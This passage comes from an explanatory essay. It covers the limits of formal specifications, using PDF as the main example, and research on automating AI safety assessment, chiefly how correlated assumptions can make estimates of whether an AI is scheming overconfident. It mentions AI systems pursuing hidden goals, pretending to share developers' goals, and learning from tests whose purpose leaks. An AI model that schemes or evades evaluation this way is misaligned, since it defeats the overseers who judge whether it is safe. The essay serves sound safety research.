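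According to Galois, a useful formal specification is usually mathematically simple, easy to reason about, clear about where the system begins and ends, broadly agreed upon, and stable as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels have specifications like this, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. Most other systems have many partial descriptions that contradict each other. A client who is asked for a specification might hand over a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that the system violates a requirement, the client may reply that the violation doesn't matter or that the requirement changed six months ago.

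The article's main example is PDF, which is hard to formalize even though it has a well-maintained public standard. When a file won't open, users blame the program, so every PDF reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and each does it a little differently. In a large collection, Galois could classify some files as clearly good and some as clearly malicious, but most fell in between. After several years of work, Galois had a formal specification that neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they ought to do.

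Deciding what counts as a PDF resembles the problem of open texture. Someone could define a PDF as a file that follows the standard exactly, just as lawmakers could define "reasonable" as 1% of turnover. That definition of a PDF would be precise, but software that enforced it would refuse many files that people now open without trouble.

Galois's article makes clear that its title overstates the case. Most systems have no complete specification, but many have some properties that everyone wants. A PDF reader, for example, should never let a file overwrite memory that doesn't belong to it, even if the file is malformed. Most of the work in scalable formal oversight could stick to security properties like this, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries did. Such proofs rule out serious bugs, though they don't show that the program does its job.

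Specifications might also become easier to write. The discussion of *rewrite all the code all the time* predicts that companies will simplify the parts of the economy they automate, which would make unambiguous requirements easier to collect. That seems likely where one company controls both ends of a process, such as a warehouse and the software that runs it. The example of PDF suggests that it is much less likely where thousands of independent programs exchange files and each gains by accepting files that contain its competitors' mistakes.

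### When sound parts don't make a sound whole

Judging whether an AI is safe also takes research, and one leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of that research. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to study the next. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming and each piece of their research is sound.

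In Lean, thousands of proved lemmas can be combined into a proved theorem because each lemma is true without exception. Experimental results always leave some doubt, and the doubt about a conclusion drawn from several results depends on how their errors are related. Suppose two sensors on a self-driving car each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If fog causes most failures and affects both sensors, the rate could be close to one in a thousand.

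Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose also that there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong after the results are in, and that if it is wrong, the results are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then

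0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

about a hundred times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 10% unless they also made the theory itself more credible. Reviewers could check every experiment and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Researchers can allow for a shared assumption they know about, but not one they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated papers to share more overlooked assumptions than human ones, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because results can be independent in every pair and still be dependent as a group. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, then whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether the coins match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

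Formal methods can help with part of this. Safety engineers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and a program can use such a diagram to calculate an overall probability. But people have to supply the connections and the numbers. If they left out the shared theory in the example, the program would do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer, 0.1%.

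Breaking the assessment into smaller questions has a similar limit, because some of the smaller questions are also fuzzy. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the model a company wants to release. Bowkis and colleagues still consider this approach useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they think how often that is true remains an open question. The answers must then be combined, which raises the problem of correlated doubts again.

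People may also find AI agents' mistakes harder to notice than human mistakes. Training an agent on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Some may be errors that no human researcher would make. An agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can read, which would reveal the test's purpose.

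### Empirical and conceptual research

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), because he thinks much of this research is ordinary science. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work, which he calls "number go up", has a clear numerical target, such as a model's error in predicting text. In most empirical science, researchers also have to interpret results and decide which experiments are worth doing, but further experiments can show that those judgments were wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people can evaluate claims only by thinking and arguing about them.

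A claim that some method detects when a model is lying belongs to empirical science. It predicts what the method will find in other models, which other researchers can test. Carlsmith argues that science has a good record of evaluating such claims, so people should be able to evaluate them when AI does the work. Conceptual research has a much weaker record, as centuries of unresolved disagreement in philosophy suggest.

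The boundary between checkable and uncheckable questions can move. Discussions of AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals were once almost entirely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of the ideas on real models.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. That delay did little damage, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

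Carlsmith agrees that a safety case for an AI is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes developers can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts mainly through empirical work, without major conceptual advances first. Those AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating conceptual work. The plan still requires someone to judge that the first AI researchers are safe enough to use, and the warning about correlated evidence applies to that judgment too.

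Both sides want to test evaluation methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts find easy to judge, then measuring whether a method helps the non-experts reach the right verdict. They also suggest using finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Success would be good evidence that a method can help novices judge as well as experts. It would be weaker evidence that the method works on research no human expert can follow, because the experimenters would have no correct answer to compare with.
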